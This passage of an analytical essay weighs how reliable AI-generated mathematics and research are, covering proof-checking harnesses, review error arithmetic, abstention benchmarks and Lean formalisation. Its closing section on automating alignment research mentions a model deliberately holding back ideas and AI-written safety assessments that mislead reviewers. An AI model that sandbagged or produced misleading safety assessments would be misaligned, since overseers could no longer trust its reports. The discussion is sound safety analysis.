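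In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used to correct them, and each repetition of the correction increased the improvement. The improvement was largest for an event and its opposite, smaller for rewordings, and smallest for the law of total probability. Correcting for both opposites and rewordings made the forecasts more consistent on both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other rules, and their Brier scores did not reliably improve.

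The lack of a gain in accuracy is possible because the forecaster returns only the answer to the original question. Changing forecasts of 60% for both an event and its opposite to 50% each is certain to improve their combined score, but it can make the returned forecast worse. If the event happens, the squared error of the original forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while that of the other forecast falls from 0.36 to 0.25. The correction would improve the original forecasts on average only if the related answers contained useful new information, and answers from the same model may contain little.

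### Checking proofs many times

A harness can use consistency as a filter by having models check a proof for errors and accepting it only when they agree that it is sound. ProofCouncil, the most successful harness in First Proof's tests, works this way. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that entered the second batch.

One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author, writes a proof and keeps notes on failed ideas. Another copy, the critic, looks for gaps and errors, and the author then revises the proof. The author can also consult a council of three models from different companies, or ask an agent with mathematical software to test a claim. The critic remembers earlier rounds, which helps it follow the changes but may also make it too accepting. The harness therefore replaces the critic every three rounds, and a proof passes only if a new critic with no memory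 of the discussion also accepts it.

The new critic did better on Problem 10. It rejected every version of the solution, whereas the critic with a memory accepted versions in seven rounds. The human referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. On Problem 8, however, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the same proof, it flagged the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious only after it was given the human solution. On Problem 3, the critic made the opposite mistake and rejected every version, including the one the referees passed.

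A critic that misreads a question the same way the author does is also unlikely to notice the mistake. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from mathematicians and received feedback on 21. Five of the solutions were complete. The mathematicians reported no false proofs among the claimed solutions, but two solutions answered an easier question than the one intended.

This checking is expensive. First Proof reports that in the third batch, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run on ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, at about $926 for each additional solution. In the second batch, the harness cost about $3,200 and the single model cost $117. First Proof did not test how Astra would do with 50 attempts, which would have cost about as much as ProofCouncil did in the third batch, and someone would still have had to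 pick out the correct proofs.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how the strictness of the checks affects the result. They used three versions of Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra to build a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The system first made 384 attempts at each problem. Two specialist versions of the model then each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. Otherwise, it used the criticisms to revise the most promising proofs for up to eight rounds. In separate tests, one version of the model checked each proof 64 times. To pass, a proof needed readable scores from at least 60 checks, and every readable score had to be full marks.

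The researchers compared several acceptance rules on 300 proofs. A jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) decided which proofs were correct, so the results depend on their judgment. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that were wrong |
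|---|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% | about 37% |
| One specialist (fine-tuned on proofs), 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | about 17% |
| Two specialists, 16 of 16 (used in the contest) | 1.1% | 81.3% | 8% |
| Two specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | about 38% |
| Two specialists, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | about 35% |

The strictest rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. This is about what we would expect if each of 16 independent checks approved a correct proof 90% of the time, since 0.9¹⁶ is about 19%. In this harness, a wrong rejection only delays the search, because the proof stays in the pool and may still be submitted, but a wrong acceptance ends the search for that problem. The same rule would be much less useful to a researcher with a single proof to check.

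Adding attempts by a different model helped more than adding attempts by the same one. Doubling one specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14 out of 30. Using about the same amount of computing for 64 attempts by the other specialist raised that number to 15, and improved the best proofs for all 30 problems much more than the doubling did.

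A proof could pass every check and still contain a serious error. One of the 25 accepted proofs relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer, but all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all 24 of their checks. At the 2026 olympiad, the harness scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own checks and the outside jury of models had both predicted about 32, because both overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which human graders gave one point each.

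## How much reliability research requires

An argument with 100 steps is sound only if every step is sound. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance. Raising that to 95% requires an error rate of about one in 2,000 steps. An argument ten times as long would need about one in 20,000 steps to have the same chance. A model that gets 99% of short questions right may still be unreliable at writing long proofs.

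### Clustered errors, repairs and second routes

The 37% figure applies when errors occur independently. In practice, one misunderstood definition can cause errors in several steps, which concentrates the errors in fewer arguments. If errors average one per 100 steps but always come in groups of five, about 82% of 100-step arguments contain no errors.

Repairing bad steps is a more reliable way to improve a long argument's chance of being sound. Suppose a reviewer finds four in five bad steps and the author fixes each one correctly. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that a 100-step argument is sound rises from 37% to 82%. A second, independent round of the same quality raises it to 96%. Real gains will be smaller, because some repairs introduce new errors.

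Having several arguments for a conclusion also helps, because the conclusion holds if any one of them is sound. If two independent arguments each have a 37% chance of being sound, there is a 60% chance that at least one is. With three, the chance is about 75%. But arguments from the same model may share a flaw, as two did on First Proof's Problem 3.

### Errors that survive review

Suppose 300 of 1,000 results are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors and reject nothing sound. They accept 700 sound results and 60 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted results are wrong. With an error rate e and a catch rate c, the share is:

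e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)]

This would fall below 1% if reviewers caught about 98% of the errors, or if the reviewers stayed the same and the authors were wrong less than 5% of the time. The table shows how other changes affect the example.

| Change to the example | Sound results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 60 | 7.9% |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 700 | 120 | 14.6% |
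| A second, independent reviewer also catches 80% | 700 | 12 | 1.7% |
| The same, but half of the errors missed by the first reviewer are invisible to the second | 700 | 36 | 4.9% |
| Authors correctly repair half of the rejected results | 820 | 60 | 6.8% |
| Authors withhold half of their wrong results | 700 | 30 | 4.1% |

Repairing rejected results hardly changes the share, because the 60 errors that the reviewers missed are still there. It mainly produces more sound results.

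A catch rate of 60% is realistic for an automated checker. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. In a separate test on published papers, people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, so about one in six was false.

Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), planting can produce odd errors that no author would make. The benchmark it introduces, MathErrataBench, instead uses corrections that mathematicians made to their own preprints. Some errors in such papers take an expert a long time to find, even though the papers read well.

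### How reliable human research is

Human reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. The AI conference NeurIPS measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

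Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

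Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reanalysed the 2014 data and separated each score into the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's usual harshness, and an opinion particular to that reviewer. Once harshness was removed, the particular opinion accounted for half of the variation in scores. Scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones, so the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as the goal, because two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

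Reviewers at such conferences judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, so these figures don't show how often they miss errors. The 2021 experiment gives only a hint. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the conference rejected because of an apparently fatal flaw, and in two others the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

Published mathematics provides more direct evidence. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers in that leading journal into Lean. Seven of the theorems were false as printed because an assumption was missing. Most of the omissions were trivial. For example, one inequality contains a logarithm that is zero in the simplest case, so the theorem has to exclude that case. By October 2026, outside teams had submitted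 accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements.

A count of papers with errors can therefore make mathematics look less reliable than it is. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system that reviews papers and translates them into Lean, reports a similar pattern in its developers' own work. Five of the seven results in one paper and 15 of the 29 in another needed revision, but the proposed repairs largely preserved the main results.

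There are only poor estimates of how often published proofs are seriously wrong. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time", but this is an impression, not a measurement. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated checker on tens of thousands of papers and reports error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. These rates are weak evidence, because Rivin gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another, and the checker made mistakes on four of the seven papers by Leonhard Euler in which it found errors.

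AI research probably has more mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers. Depending on the conference or journal, 24% to 36% of the papers had at least one mistake that might affect the results or how readers understand them. One paper described a dataset as 100 times larger than it was.

Researchers make progress with a literature that contains many errors, so it is unreasonable to demand that AI make none. But many human errors are slips that a specialist can fix in a line. An AI-written proof that relies on a false citation for its main step has a more serious flaw, even if both count as one error.

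### The cost of checking and the cost of a missed error

The acceptable error rate in research depends on how much a missed error would cost and how much it costs to check. A check is worthwhile when it costs less than the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance that the check catches it and the cost of missing it. Suppose a check costs $1,000 in expert time and catches 80% of errors. If a missed error would waste $10,000 of later work, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 1 in 8. If a missed error would cost $10 million, that threshold falls to 1 in 8,000.

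A result that passes a check may still be too risky to use. In the example where 700 sound results and 60 wrong ones are accepted, using an accepted result does more good than harm on average only if a wrong one does less than 700/60, or about 12 times, as much harm as a sound one does good. A mathematician looking for ideas can accept far worse odds because she will rework the argument anyway.

Missed errors do more damage as other people build on them. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes a mistake in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further mistakes. In another case, a false theorem appeared in 1937, Gustave Choquet generalised it in 1944, and R. H. Bing refuted it with a counterexample only in 1948. A model that writes hundreds of papers citing one another could build much more on a false result in a week than mathematicians did in those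 11 years.

### Knowing when not to answer

An author who withholds doubtful results saves reviewers work and reduces the number of errors they miss. A language model can similarly abstain, which means declining to give an answer that may be wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure abstention. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined.

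Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, guessed at maximum effort on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Its *All evaluations* lists 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

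These rates don't show how often a model's answers are wrong, because a more accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, so it failed to answer at least 21% of the questions correctly. At its rate of 59%, it must have given wrong answers to at least 12% of the full set (0.59 × 21%). A model can also have a low rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

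The firm's net score combines the two by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. A model that got 75 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declined 10, would score 60. One that got 50 right and 2 wrong, and declined 48, would score 48. The first model would score higher even though 17% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 4% of the second model's.

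Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model should answer only when that likelihood is above 90%, and the second model is much more useful. First Proof applies the same principle by giving wrong proofs negative scores.

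A model can also detect gaps in its factual recall more easily than gaps in its reasoning. It may decline to give a date it can't recall but fail to flag that its proof skips a case. In research, declining the whole task is often wasteful. A proof with one step marked as unproved is still useful, because an expert can see where to look.

### When a formal check replaces trust

Lean catches effectively every invalid proof, so the proofs it accepts from a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts are as trustworthy as those from a model that always succeeds, though the first model costs more to run.

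Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that anyone who publishes mathematics obtained from a language model should have to supply a formal proof. This goes further than the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a widely endorsed set of norms for mathematicians, which asks for one where feasible and appropriate. Boldt anticipates the objection that other mathematicians face no such rule, and replies that people who report AI results have done less work themselves and that referees need protection from large numbers of quickly generated papers. He also wants authors to publish their prompts and explain the proof in their own words, since a formal proof may not help readers understand the result.

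The remaining weak point is that Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Browning and colleagues, a team of mathematicians, spent ten months writing the 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, had made 511 corrections by October 2026.

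Formal checking also doesn't yet cover all of mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers from the *Annals* by how hard it would be just to state each main theorem in Lean. They put 74 in the two hardest categories, largely because Lean's library still lacks the necessary definitions, and formalised none of the 74.

### Expert review and public correction

Other fields have made progress without formal proof. 19th-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. On this view, AI authors need only be good enough for experts to find the mistakes that matter, since others will eventually find the rest. Public correction can work quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of its October release.

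Such correction depends on people having the time and motivation to look for mistakes. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) expresses concern that nobody takes responsibility for correctness and that readers who report errors become outcasts. Time is also getting scarcer. Bianchi and colleagues note that submissions to one AI conference, ICLR, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. If reviewers spend less time on each paper, they will probably catch a smaller share of errors, and authors will need to be more reliable to keep the published error rate from rising.

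### Work that nobody can verify completely

The case for demanding a trustworthy author is strongest where neither experiments nor proofs can settle a question. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a much-discussed essay from 2025, considers whether AI could take over research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divides research by how people evaluate it:

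- **"Number go up":** a measurable score either improves or doesn't, as with a model's success at predicting text.
- **"Normal science":** researchers interpret experiments or check mathematics, and have a good record of reaching agreement.
- **"Conceptual research":** people can only think and argue about the work, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, and their record is much weaker.

He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by following its arguments, or by asking whether its authors are competent and honest. Evidence about the process matters more when the reader can follow less of the work.

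Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, which would let AI systems run many experiments on how to supervise conceptual work. For example, suppose researchers can grade problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third. They could train a model on the first level and test whether it also performs well on the second. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on the third.

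One critic of the essay replied that a reader can usually verify an objection that a model raises, but can't verify a model's assurance that nothing is missing. The critic gave an example from biology, where some sources put the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals at about 1 millisecond and others at about 10. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both figures. According to the critic, the researchers who reported the shorter time had measured how quickly the chemicals drift out of the gap between cells and mistaken this for reabsorption.

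Carlsmith answered that an experiment could probably test this explanation once someone had proposed it. He thinks getting a model to propose such ideas, if it isn't deliberately holding back, is much like getting it to propose a better language model design. The two tasks do seem similarly difficult, but overlooking a way that a safety argument could fail may make the argument's conclusion false, whereas overlooking a better design is only a missed opportunity.

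Carlsmith accepts that the stakes differ. When a mistake ruins a training run, the developers can try again, but they may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a powerful system is safe. A commenter on his essay *can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong adds that developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, but have only fallible human judgment to measure progress in alignment.

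*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this worry. It argues that AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. Training a model to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In the earlier formula, the error rate e falls, but so does the catch rate c for the errors that remain.

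They also expect AI-written studies to share more of their mistakes than human ones, because the same model may write all of them. For example, suppose ten studies conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If the whole risk comes from one assumption that all ten share, the probability is 20%.

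Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and it doesn't establish how common such errors are. It does identify a difficulty with Carlsmith's proposal, which is that nobody can directly confirm that good performance has carried over to tasks nobody can mark. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't, to see which ones help the non-experts reach the right verdict. The fairly close agreement among LMCA's raters suggests that such tests are possible for individual philosophical arguments. It is harder to test whether a whole body of arguments has left something out.

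### Correct until refuted

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes "critique-resilient" benchmarking for questions that are too hard for people to answer or mark. An answer counts as correct until a critic convincingly refutes it, so no one has to certify that it is right. The critics are other models, and each must point to a specific fault that a person can check without following the whole answer, for example by giving a counterexample to a lemma.

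The test has three stages:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to refute the answer or show that the question is ambiguous, and a single successful objection eliminates the question.
2. A second model answers the question. The first model either accepts this answer or criticises it. It may also object that the answer omits steps that a reader would need to check it.
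3. A panel of models not involved in the dispute votes on the criticism. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the other cases.

Each model gets two scores from the results, one for answering and one for setting hard questions and finding faults. The probability that the answering model wins is 1/(1 + e^−(β − α − δ)), where β is its answering score, α is the question-setter's score and δ is the extra difficulty of the question. If β is 1 greater than α + δ, the answering model should win 73% of the time.

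Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The scores correlated with the models' results on ordinary benchmarks and were stable when the researchers resampled the data. Rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism means only that these critics found nothing a judge would uphold in the time they had. Five critics that each catch half of all errors will together catch 97% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they all miss the same ones. The stable rankings are weak evidence against shared errors, because an error that every model makes and none detects would barely affect the order. A unanimous panel's decision is final, so a mistake shared by all its members would never reach a person.

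The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. It also works best where a critic can show an error briefly, as in mathematics and programming. When a safety argument omits a possible failure, it may contain no faulty line, and no one will refute it until a critic thinks of that failure.
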